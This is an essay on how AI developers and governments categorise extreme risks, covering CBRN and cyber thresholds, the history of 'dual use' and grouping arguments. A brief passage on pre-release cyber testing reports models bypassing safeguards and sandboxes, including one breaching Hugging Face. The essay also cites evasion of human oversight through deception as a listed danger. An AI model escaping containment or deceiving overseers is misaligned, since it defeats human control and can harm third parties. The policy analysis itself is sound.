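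Kallenborn's evidence on public opinion is weaker than his argument about new weapons. In a 2012 *Washington Post* poll, 17 percent of respondents favoured military intervention in Syria. Support rose to 63 percent if the government used chemical weapons on civilians, and to 70 percent if it lost control of its stockpile. Kallenborn infers that people care about chemical weapons in their own right, and not merely because they confuse them with nuclear weapons. But by then Americans had heard chemical weapons called weapons of mass destruction for two decades, so the poll doesn't show whether the taboo is independent of the label or partly a result of it.

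The treaty argument is also weaker than it seems, because the agreements that have led to the most disarmament each cover one kind of weapon. Negotiators deliberately separated biological from chemical weapons around 1970 because an agreement on biological weapons looked easier to reach, and they finished the chemical convention two decades later. This record supports strong taboos against particular weapons better than it supports grouping them all under one name. Kallenborn's remaining argument is the open clause, which no replacement label offers.

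### How AI companies took the group apart

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework kept CBRN as a single category. OpenAI (2023) said it grouped risks for "operational efficiencies" and to keep the list compact. It also wanted each category to have its own specialists, tests and safeguards. CBRN is an odd category by that standard, since a virologist who can judge advice about growing a pathogen usually can't judge advice about the core of a nuclear bomb.

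The thresholds already leaned towards biology. OpenAI's example of a person with basic training was someone who had taken an introductory biology course. Its benchmark for a highly dangerous new threat was a "Class A" biological agent, a term it borrowed from the US Centers for Disease Control for agents that spread easily and kill many of the people they infect. OpenAI also thought wider access called for drastic action especially in biology and chemistry, where the material requirements for an attack are less demanding.

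In the 2025 revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list. It gave biological tests priority over chemical ones because the potential severity is higher. Severity alone can't explain the arrangement, because nuclear weapons would then come first. OpenAI seems to have first asked which weapons a model could realistically help a small group make, then ranked those by severity.

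Unlike the biological thresholds, the nuclear entry on the research list requires that a model could speed up the development of a nuclear threat, or access to one, "while remaining undetected". This condition makes some sense, because other governments have a decent chance of noticing a nuclear programme and stopping it. A biological weapon needs much less equipment, and most of that equipment has ordinary uses. If a model reached the nuclear level, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government.

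OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in May 2026, in the framework it wrote for regulators. It noted that building a working nuclear weapon requires substantial classified knowledge, fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction) and specialised equipment.

This argument combines two different reasons. Nuclear material is scarce, which makes an attack less likely whatever information a model can provide. Nuclear weapons information is also classified, which makes the risk hard for a company to measure but isn't evidence that the risk is small. If a government laboratory tested a model and found that it gave dangerous nuclear advice, that would resolve the measurement problem, but plutonium would still be scarce.

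Neither reason fits radiological weapons very well. A dirty bomb needs no chain reaction, no fissile material and little secret information, and hospitals and factories around the world use radioactive sources. OpenAI may have judged that such a weapon would kill too few people to meet its definition of severe harm, which is roughly Kallenborn's view. But its published explanation is almost entirely about nuclear weapons, and OpenAI seems to have moved radiological weapons with them mostly because the two are usually grouped together.

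Anthropic's 2026 policy similarly replaced CBRN thresholds with chemical and biological ones, without separating chemistry from biology. Its two levels distinguish known weapons from novel ones, so a known nerve agent and a known pathogen fall under the same threshold, even though OpenAI tested biology first because biological weapons could cause more deaths.

Panofsky wanted to remove chemical weapons from the category of weapons of mass destruction because they kill too few people. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept chemical weapons among their thresholds and left out nuclear weapons, which kill the most. They disagree with Panofsky less than this suggests, because he was mainly asking what a weapon does once somebody has it, while the companies ask whom a model could help to get one. For terrorism specifically, his ranking was close to theirs.

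### Whether cyberattacks meet the 1948 test

The US senators' 2024 list has cyber where a CBRN list has radiological weapons. Some security analysts had already considered counting cyber weapons as weapons of mass destruction (WMD). In 2021, Mauroni and colleagues suggested that an "out-of-control cyber weapon" might qualify because it could spread around the world and damage industrial systems. They left the question open but said cybersecurity organisations should join WMD discussions either way, because physical and digital systems are now so closely connected.

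Kallenborn's argument about drone swarms shows how the case might go. He holds that a large swarm of armed, fully autonomous drones could plausibly count because it can cause mass harm and can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. He concedes that a swarm is unlikely to match a city-destroying bomb, and compares it to chemical weapons, some biological weapons and perhaps small nuclear ones. (His working figure of 1,000 drones, each with a hand grenade's worth of explosive, is a rule of thumb, as he admits.)

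Some malware has a similar profile, because a program that copies itself from machine to machine can reach victims its author did not intend. In 2017, for example, the NotPetya attack on Ukraine disrupted companies in many other countries. If such a program disabled safety systems at chemical plants, or cut off electricity across a region in winter, the deaths could well be comparable to those from a chemical attack. That would be enough to meet the 1948 clause, which does not require the weapon to explode.

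The word "characteristics" is hard to apply to cyberattacks. A nerve agent is poisonous wherever it is released, but a program that opens circuit breakers through one make of control equipment does nothing on a computer without that equipment, and it may stop working when the manufacturer fixes the flaw it exploits. Because the destructive effect depends on both the code and the target, it is hard to identify a class of cyber weapons with a typical destructive effect, as one can for nerve agents or hydrogen bombs.

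Malware isn't necessarily indiscriminate, either. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, infected many other computers but did no physical damage unless it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. Malware designed this carefully is more selective than most bombs. Only some malware therefore has Kallenborn's second property.

Counting all cyberattacks as weapons of mass destruction would also make the category too broad, because most hacking is espionage, theft or extortion. American criminal law already applies the term to pressure-cooker bombs. Extending it to all hacking would stretch it much further, and people would eventually stop being alarmed by it.

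There is little support for including cyberattacks in the shared taboo and shared treaties that defenders of the WMD category use to justify it. Major powers maintain military hacking units and use them in peacetime. No treaty bans cyber weapons, and inspectors would struggle to enforce one. Panofsky noted that even the very intrusive UN inspections in Iraq could not rule out hidden chemical and biological stocks, and attack code fits on a memory stick. It is also unclear what the Outer Space Treaty would forbid if malware counted as a WMD. Presumably a satellite could not carry attack code in its memory, although the same code could reach the same targets from a laptop in any office.

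Calling cyberattacks weapons of mass destruction might help to create a taboo against them, but it also revives Panofsky's worry. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 already allowed for nuclear use in response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilian infrastructure, and many readers took this to cover cyberattacks. Formally classing cyberattacks as weapons of mass destruction would make a nuclear response easier to justify, even though governments often struggle to establish who attacked them.

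### Erased files, hospitals and power grids

The objections to treating cyberattacks as a class of WMD are strong, but they are much weaker against the claim that a particular cyberattack could do comparable harm. Whether an attack could do so depends more on its target than on its technique.

Suppose an attacker erases every file at a large insurance company. The loss might be enormous, and customers could wait months for their money, but nobody is poisoned or crushed, and the company can restore whatever it backed up. Calling this destruction of data comparable to a chemical weapon would stretch the 1948 definition a long way.

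Now suppose that the same program erases a hospital's records. Doctors lose test results and allergy warnings, operations stop, and ambulances have to drive further. Some patients may die as a result, but the deaths would be hard to count because many of the patients were already seriously ill. Staff can prevent some deaths by working on paper and sending patients elsewhere. An attack on one hospital probably falls well short of the test. An attack on every hospital in a country at once is harder to rule out, because there would be nowhere to send the patients.

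Attacks on power grids vary just as much in their effects. If an attacker opens circuit breakers, engineers can close them again, and Ukrainian operators restored electricity within hours of such an attack in 2015. Replacing large transformers that an attacker has wrecked can take many months. In a blackout that long, hospitals would run short of generator fuel, and pumps would stop supplying clean water. Of the cases here, a long blackout over a wide area most plausibly meets the 1948 test, because it would involve physical damage and the loss of things people need to stay alive.

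AI companies mostly use different criteria. In 2023 OpenAI defined its cybersecurity category by harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems, the standard goals of computer security. Stealing a document damages confidentiality, so the category covered document theft as well as cyberattacks that cause blackouts. The top threshold was more selective in one respect, since it required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". In 2025 OpenAI changed this to "many hardened real-world critical systems". The new wording fits an attack on a power grid better than one on an insurance company, although "critical" could also describe a bank's systems.

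OpenAI's lower threshold, "High", follows a different logic from the WMD category. OpenAI's stated concern at this level is that a model could automate existing kinds of attack and greatly increase their volume, upsetting the balance between attackers and defenders. OpenAI also counts large enough economic damage as severe harm. Thousands of ordinary ransomware attacks could therefore add up to the kind of harm its framework is meant to prevent, even if none of them resembled a weapon on the 1948 list.

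## What "dual use" means in science, software and AI

Many documents on extreme AI risk describe dangerous AI abilities as "dual-use". The term is older than the field, and it means different things in export law, biology and AI policy.

| Where | The two uses | Typical example | What the label leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Civil and military | A laser or a sensor | The seller may need a licence |
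| Life sciences | Beneficial and harmful | An experiment that makes a virus spread more easily | Review before the work starts |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023–2025) | Not spelled out; the order lists dangers instead | A very large general-purpose AI model | The developer had to report to the US government |

Something can be dual-use in one sense and not in another. A customs officer would treat a thermal camera as dual-use because both fire brigades and armies buy it, but a biosafety committee would have no reason to review it. An experiment on a crop disease may be of no interest to armies but still worry the committee, because a lone saboteur could misuse the results.

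### Civil and military use

The European Union's 2021 export regulation, quoted in Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force*, defines dual-use items as those "which can be used for both civil and military purposes", including software and technology. The definition also covers anything that could help to make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The controlled goods in EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* range from nuclear materials to electronics, lasers and aircraft engines. Unlisted items also need authorisation if they are intended for such weapons, so an ordinary pump can become a controlled item because of who is buying it.

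The regulation also controls surveillance technology that a buyer is likely to use for internal repression. Secret police reading a dissident's email is not ordinarily considered a military use, so the dual-use category had already broadened before anyone applied it to AI.

### Intrusion software and the security researchers

That stretch began in 2013 at the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods and enforce them through their own laws. The Arab Spring had shown that repressive governments were using commercial Western software to spy on activists. Britain and France responded by getting "intrusion software" added to the lists (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

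The definition of intrusion software had two parts. The software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to either extract or alter data, or change the normal path of a program so that it would run instructions from outside. The arrangement controlled products for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. This was apparently meant to leave researchers free to exchange malware samples while controlling the surveillance kits that companies sell to police and intelligence agencies.

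Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security Research...*, argued that the controls still covered defenders' tools because the definition of intrusion software treated a technique, changing how other programs run, as if it were intrusion. Antivirus programs, remote management tools and operating systems all use this technique. Detours, a Microsoft software library that intercepts running programs, fitted the definitions of both intrusion software and a controlled product, although engineers use it to monitor, debug and patch software. Malware samples were not controlled, but this helped researchers less than it seemed to, because they increasingly need to exchange tools that find flaws and generate exploits automatically.

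One proposal was to control software that sends data out of a computer without permission, since spying depends on it. This would probably have served the original purpose of protecting dissidents. It would do much less about extreme risks, because a program that wrecks a power grid doesn't need to send any data out.

Privacy International, which had pressed the British government to restrict exports of surveillance software, conceded in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* that it is often hard to tell legitimate research from the products that such controls target.

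The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), commenters mainly objected that the entries were too broad, that licensing would burden legitimate business, and that the control on development technology could cripple security research. The department withdrew the proposal, and the United States returned to Wassenaar to seek narrower wording, failing in 2016 and succeeding in December 2017. The new text covered products for the "command and control" of intrusion software and exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents.

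The American rule took effect in March 2022, according to *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022). It lets companies export cybersecurity items to most destinations without applying for a licence, with tighter limits for certain governments and countries. This licence exception doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item on a computer system without the system owner's authorisation.

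After more than eight years, the rule had come to depend heavily on the buyer, the destination and the owner's permission, as well as on what the code does. That seems right, because a ransomware gang and a tester hired by the hospital may run the same program against a hospital's network, but only the tester has the hospital's permission. A chatbot that receives a request for exploit code usually can't check who is asking, where the code will go or whether the network's owner has agreed.

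### From experiments of concern to a funding ban

Biologists use "dual use" for a different problem. The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair, described a "dual use" dilemma in which the same technologies can be used to benefit people or to commit bioterrorism. The committee worried that someone might steal dangerous agents from a laboratory, and that published results or techniques might help someone create new ones. At the time, no national or international body had the authority to review an experiment before it began and weigh its potential for misuse against its benefits.

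The committee proposed such a review for seven classes of "experiments of concern", those that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
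- enable someone to turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

The committee did not want to ban these experiments. A careful vaccine researcher might have good reason to do some of them, for instance to learn whether a vaccine would still work against a mutated virus. Local biosafety committees would review the plans first and refer difficult cases to a national panel. Scientists and journals would still decide what to publish. The committee thought that vague restrictions on "sensitive" findings would discourage biodefence research, and that this would do more damage than the occasional publication of something dangerous.

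The US government adopted a policy on "dual use research of concern" in 2012, shortly after two laboratories had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The words "of concern" limited the term to research that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat with broad consequences, and the policy covered only 15 agents and toxins. A second policy in 2014 gave research institutions their own duties, and guidance in 2017 dealt separately with potential pandemic pathogens. In 2024 the government combined the two oversight systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* gives 6 May 2025 as the date the combined policy was to take effect.

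On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It directed officials to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly meaning work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, and to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed parts of the order but warned that it also put at risk research that protects Americans from those threats.

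The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a government contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, and officials released it on 28 July.

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research with a biological agent if the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and is capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are close to the Fink committee's seven, but the policy drops weaponisation as a separate heading and adds making a host population more susceptible to an agent and recreating an eradicated or extinct agent. (The Fink report had put the synthesis of smallpox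 virus under weaponisation.) Research with only the potential to lead to one of these outcomes can still receive federal funding after an independent review, which is meant to ensure that the work stays out of the prohibited class.

The Fink committee's list therefore covered research for institutions to examine, while its successor mostly covers research that agencies should not fund. The test for inclusion has also changed. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a move away from a limited list of regulated pathogens towards the likely consequences of the research.

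This is a severity test, though not a very demanding one. The policy's examples include a surge of hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Such trade losses would usually fall far short of extreme harm as Shevlane and colleagues defined it.

The new policy mentions "dual use" only in the titles of the documents it replaces. A plausible reason is that the policy covers accidents as well as misuse. A modified virus that escapes from a laboratory can cause a great deal of harm without anyone having used it.

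### The dual-use foundation model

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, brought the term into AI policy. A "foundation model" is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that:

- learned from broad data
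- generally uses self-supervision, meaning that it learns from the data itself and not from labels that people have added
- has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model
- is applicable across a wide range of contexts
- performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety

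The order gave three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful offensive cyber operations, by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities across a wide range of potential targets
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

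A model with the underlying ability met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, such as making it refuse every request about nerve agents.

The definition doesn't mention civil and military use, or beneficial use. The drafters presumably assumed that a model applicable in so many contexts would have plenty of good uses. The danger from loss of control fits the name worst, because a model that deceives its operators isn't being put to a second use by anyone. The order defined a class of large models with dangerous abilities, and "dual-use" was mostly a familiar label for them.

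The term "dual-use" was soon applied loosely. In its report on models whose weights anyone can download, NTIA, the telecommunications agency within the Commerce Department, used "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms, though it acknowledged that not every foundation model necessarily has dual-use capabilities.

The order required developers to report their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of safety tests. Until the government issued testing guidance, the required results were those on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over "real or virtual events", and self-replication. Compared with the definition, this list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and adds influence over events.

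President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, has a category of "covered frontier models" and relies on voluntary oversight without formal licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* interprets the new order as treating advanced AI as a potential dual-use tool, and compares AI to sensors and other technologies that have civilian and military applications. This comparison returns the term to its meaning in export control.

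### A drug-discovery model that designed poisons

The best-known demonstration of dual use in AI is an experiment described in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues. It used software that a small American drug company relied on to propose new molecules. The company normally set the software to avoid molecules that the software predicted would be toxic, but for a conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers had it search for them instead.

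In less than six hours, the software produced about 40,000 molecules that scored above the researchers' threshold. They included VX, a nerve agent that was not in its training data, and several other known chemical weapons. Many of the rest were new, and the software predicted that some would be more toxic than known agents.

These were predictions on a computer. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, measure their toxicity, or assess whether a chemist could make them. The experiment also did not deal with obtaining the ingredients, producing a useful quantity, keeping the product stable, or releasing it in a way that would injure people. The result is good evidence that a tool for finding medicines can also propose poisons, but weak evidence that it would help a terrorist, since chemists have known about VX and sarin for decades and the hard part is making and using them. A state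 with its own chemists and laboratories might get more out of a list of new candidates.

### Language models and biological design tools

A biological design tool is a specialised model trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, that predicts how biological molecules behave or proposes new ones. Its output means little to someone without the training to interpret it, and it usually can't explain anything, whereas a language model can explain a laboratory method to a beginner in plain English.

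In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink argued that language models mainly lower the barriers for people who lack expertise, so that more of them could cause harm, whereas biological design tools could increase the maximum harm by helping experts make something worse than what exists in nature. The two also combine, because language models can increasingly operate specialised software for their users.

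The company frameworks and the EU's rules apply to general-purpose models, so they cover language models but generally not design tools. Executive Order 14110 was a partial exception. Its definition also covered only models usable in a wide range of contexts, but its interim reporting rule applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

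The largest version of ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, has 98 billion parameters and took about 10^24 operations to train. That is ten times the order's biological threshold and a hundredth of its general one. The US senators' proposal of April 2024 used the general threshold even for bioengineering models, so it would not have covered ESM3. Urbina's software would almost certainly not have met either of the order's thresholds, because it was small and worked with drug-like molecules instead of biological sequences.

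The 2026 biology policy also leaves design tools mostly unrestricted. Purely computational research remains eligible for federal money, even when scientists use it to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The restrictions begin when a proposal includes plans to create the agent in a laboratory. For now, an interagency group will monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the policy does not ban AI in hazardous biological projects.

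There is a sensible case for drawing the line there, because a design on a computer can't infect anyone and laboratory work is easier to inspect. But it means that a company may test under its framework whether a chatbot can coach a novice, while no comparable rule requires anyone to test the tool an expert would use.

### What the word can and cannot pick out

The term "dual-use" on its own excludes very little. Fertiliser and explosives share some of their chemistry. Explaining how vaccines work partly means explaining what a pathogen would have to evade, and anyone who can run a computer network knows a good deal that would help an intruder. A general-purpose model learns all of this from the same books. A list of extreme risks that included every dual-use ability would cover most of a university's science courses.

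Requiring both severity and uplift makes the list much shorter. Severity alone would include a school textbook's account of nuclear fission, because fission can destroy a city, even though the textbook brings nobody noticeably closer to having a bomb. Uplift alone would include a model that is very good at teaching people to pick locks. A model that could guide a novice through producing a dangerous pathogen would meet both conditions.

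Executive Order 14110 included versions of both. It required a serious risk, and its CBRN example required that the model *substantially* lower the barrier for non-experts. The order would have covered the same models without the word "dual-use" in its key term. The Wassenaar definition, by contrast, described what software does but not how much harm it could cause, which helps explain why it covered a debugging library.

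The reply is that the term instead marks areas where refusing every request would block a lot of legitimate work. A company can refuse all requests for sexual images of children without losing any legitimate customers. But if it refuses all requests for exploit code, it also turns away the people who test a hospital's defences, and if it blocks virology, it becomes useless to vaccine researchers. The comments on the 2015 export rule are decent evidence that broad restrictions have this effect, since they were largely about legitimate work that the rule would have obstructed. This is also why some developers give vetted security teams fuller access to a model's cyber abilities.

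This reply is convincing, but it makes dual use a claim about how much legitimate use a safeguard would block, not about how large the risk is. It also works better for particular abilities than for whole categories. Nuclear physics and advice on the core of a warhead would both come under "CBRN", but the first has many civilian users and the second has almost none outside government laboratories, which have their own experts. In cyber, finding a flaw in widely used software helps the people who repair it about as much as those who would exploit it, but very few defenders need help writing a ransom note.

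## The arguments for grouping these risks

Nearly every useful ability is dual-use, so a company needs further reasons to list only a few as extreme risks. OpenAI published its reasons in 2023 and revised them in April 2025. Two months later the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published similar reasons.

### The reasons companies give

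OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* had four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI defended its "grouping and naming" of these risks partly on technical grounds. Developers can often bring out more of a model's ability in one field with further training or prompts tailored to that field, so OpenAI wanted to test a specially adapted model in each category. Separate categories also let it restrict dangerous help in one field without disrupting the model's other uses. Because abilities improve at different rates, a rise in any one category was enough to trigger the framework's commitments.

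These are good reasons for keeping risks apart, but OpenAI also gave two reasons for putting cyberattacks and nerve agents in the same document. One was administrative convenience. The other was to find the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. On this view, the list is a set of warning signs, and it is complete if every catastrophe would set off at least one of them.

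The grouping probably also came partly from habit. In an update for the 2023 AI summit, OpenAI reported that before it released GPT-4 that March, outside testers had examined whether the model could help with CBRN weapons, as well as its cyber, tool-use and self-replication risks. The framework, published nine months after the release, covered mostly the same risks and added persuasion.

The 2025 revision replaced these considerations with five criteria. To be a Tracked Category, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new (beyond what the tools of 2021 allowed), and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

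The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives four features that make a risk suitable for a company framework: heightened marginal risk, severity and scale, credibility, and velocity and irreversibility. These correspond closely to four of OpenAI's criteria, but the Forum leaves out the remaining one, measurability. It includes "advanced autonomous behavior" among the domains on which consensus is emerging, while conceding that nobody has an established way of assessing it. Under OpenAI's criteria, the lack of an established method would be a reason to keep most of that domain on the research list.

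The other two domains of consensus are CBRN and advanced cyber threats. The consensus is fairly modest, since the Forum claims only that each member's framework covers at least two of the three domains. The companies also consult one another. OpenAI says it uses feedback from the Forum, among other bodies, when choosing its categories, so the similarity of the companies' lists is weaker evidence than it would be if each had worked alone.

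Neither OpenAI nor the Forum sets out its reasoning step by step. Spelled out, it amounts to five arguments, which support rather different conclusions.

### Very large harm

1. Developers should reserve their most demanding safeguards for risks of very large harm.
2. Biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear and cyber attacks could each cause harm that large.
3. So a list of such risks should include all of these domains.

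One objection to grouping these domains is that they differ greatly in how much harm they could do. A pandemic or a nuclear explosion could kill enormous numbers of people, but a dirty bomb probably couldn't, and most cyberattacks injure nobody.

The reply is that each domain only has to reach a minimum level of harm for the argument to hold. OpenAI's definition of severe harm makes this easier by counting money as well as lives, so a cyberattack can qualify through economic damage alone. But the definition has no upper limit, so an attack that killed 3,000 people and one that killed three million would both meet it. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its framework as addressing risks "in proportion to their severity", which suggests that the risks on its list are not equally severe.

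Severity alone is also too broad a criterion. Wars and financial crises can do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but no company framework has a category for financial crises. The criterion also has to connect the harm to what a model can do.

### Scarce expertise

1. Some people would cause very large harm if they could.
2. In each domain, they mainly lack expertise.
3. A sufficiently capable model could supply it.
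4. So developers should watch for that ability in each domain.

OpenAI's 2023 framework contains versions of this argument for both cyber and CBRN. It describes executing a cyberattack as "a scarce skill that is generally learned from experience". For weapons, it mentions tacit knowledge (practical know-how that textbooks leave out), information about suppliers, and plans for distribution.

Expertise is not the main obstacle in every domain, though. Even with perfect advice, a physicist would still lack the plutonium for a nuclear weapon. In cyber, criminal gangs already include many competent hackers.

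The argument still holds if expertise is only one obstacle and enough people could overcome the others. This weaker premise fits pathogens well but not nuclear weapons. It fits hacking in a different way, because a model can do the work itself as well as explain it. Automating attacks, the concern behind OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold, removes a bottleneck even for groups that already have the skills. The main worry in biology is that more people could carry out attacks, and cyber adds the worry that existing attackers could attack far more often.

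The same argument applies to persuasion. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that strong persuasion is rare and takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a highly polished podcast, and that a model could produce it with almost no effort. Anyone who groups cyber with CBRN because both depend on scarce skill needs another reason to leave persuasion out.

### Graded access

1. Each domain involves abilities with both legitimate and harmful uses.
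2. Refusing everyone would block too much good work, and helping everyone would be too dangerous.
3. Developers can give trusted users more help than they give to strangers.
4. So each domain needs graded access.

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI calls its tracked categories "dual-use" and presents safeguards as a way to gain their benefits. Under the framework itself, a developer can establish that a model is safe enough from malicious users by showing that users cannot extract the dangerous help, that monitors will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or that the people with access won't misuse it. Only the last of these is graded access, which OpenAI calls "trust-based access".

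Refusals block far less legitimate work in warhead design than in virology. The way to check who deserves trust also differs by field. A university can vouch for a virologist, but many people who find software flaws work alone, with no employer to vouch for them.

A defender of the argument can answer that refusing everyone is simply one setting of graded access, in which the top grade has no members outside government. This is fair, but it makes the conclusion quite weak. It now amounts to saying that a developer should decide who gets what in each domain, which is also how pharmacies handle drugs. It supports shared machinery, such as identity checks and logs, but separate rules for using it. (None of this works for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer no longer controls access.)

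### Testing before release

1. A threshold is only useful if a developer can tell whether a model has reached it.
2. Testers can measure the dangerous abilities in each domain before release.
3. So thresholds are a suitable tool for each domain.

OpenAI's biological tests follow five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They cover skills such as troubleshooting laboratory work and ordering materials over the internet, and are mostly stand-ins for making a weapon. Cyber tests can be close to the real act, because testers can give a model a practice network and see whether it breaks in.

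Nuclear weapons are the clearest counterexample, since OpenAI believes nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. Cohere similarly left nuclear, radiological and self-replication risks out of its framework because it considered the methods for researching their likelihood immature.

But whether someone can test for a risk depends on who is testing and what tools they have, and both can change. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry. The benchmark came out of Scale's partnership with the US government's AI testing centre, whose agreements with developers also allow classified testing. A company that can't test its model's nuclear advice itself may be able to have someone else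 do it.

Testing a model's cyber skills before release carries a risk that a written biology exam doesn't, because a model searching for vulnerabilities can leave the practice network. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes incidents in 2026 in which models bypassed safeguards and sandboxes during testing, and reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers therefore need strong containment before they run a cyber test, but not before they give a model written questions about pathogens.

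There is also a danger of focusing only on risks that can be measured, when others can be just as serious. OpenAI's Research Categories are a reasonable response because they let the company keep working on risks it can't yet measure, but they only help with the risks that OpenAI includes in them.

### Agencies and laws that already exist

1. Companies need governments' help with extreme risks, including access to secrets and legal powers.
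2. For each domain, governments already have specialist agencies and laws.
3. So companies should list risks by domain, roughly as governments divide them.

The Forum hints at this argument when it notes that many governments already recognise the risks in company frameworks, and that international laws and norms apply to some of those risks.

In the United States, companies deal mainly with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Its work covers the use of AI for offensive hacking and for help with weapons, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

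CAISI has the support of agencies that each know one domain better than it does. It convenes them in the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on national security and AI. At its launch in November 2024, the taskforce included the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health.

Cyber risks have their own testing arrangements. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) relayed American press reports that the National Security Agency was testing Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models.

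Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), like CAISI in the US, is a general testing body that works across domains and turns to specialist agencies for knowledge it lacks. When the government gave it that name in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, and it partners with the National Cyber Security Centre.

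This arrangement affects the companies' lists. OpenAI draws on legal mandates and US government advice when it chooses categories. It also planned to ask government agencies to evaluate the cyber abilities of Astra, then a forthcoming model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). If an agency can test for a danger, the danger more easily meets OpenAI's requirement that it be measurable. Government secrecy had the opposite effect on nuclear weapons, helping to move them to the research list. For persuasion, OpenAI cited an industry standard and state legislation but no security agency.

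The choice of categories risks becoming circular, because companies list the dangers that governments can test for, and governments build tests based on those lists. A danger that no agency clearly covers may therefore go unaddressed for a long time.

The premise that suitable agencies exist is also weaker than it sounds. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI, and that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Its director left the following month. In November it still had no permanent leader, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

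But an agency can be useful without having power over companies. AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, yet Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic credited it with finding several vulnerabilities in documents about their 2026 models, and credited CAISI with none. The existence of these agencies is therefore a decent reason to organise a list by domain, but a poor reason to think the listed risks are the largest, because an agency's strength depends on budgets and politics as well as on the size of the risk.

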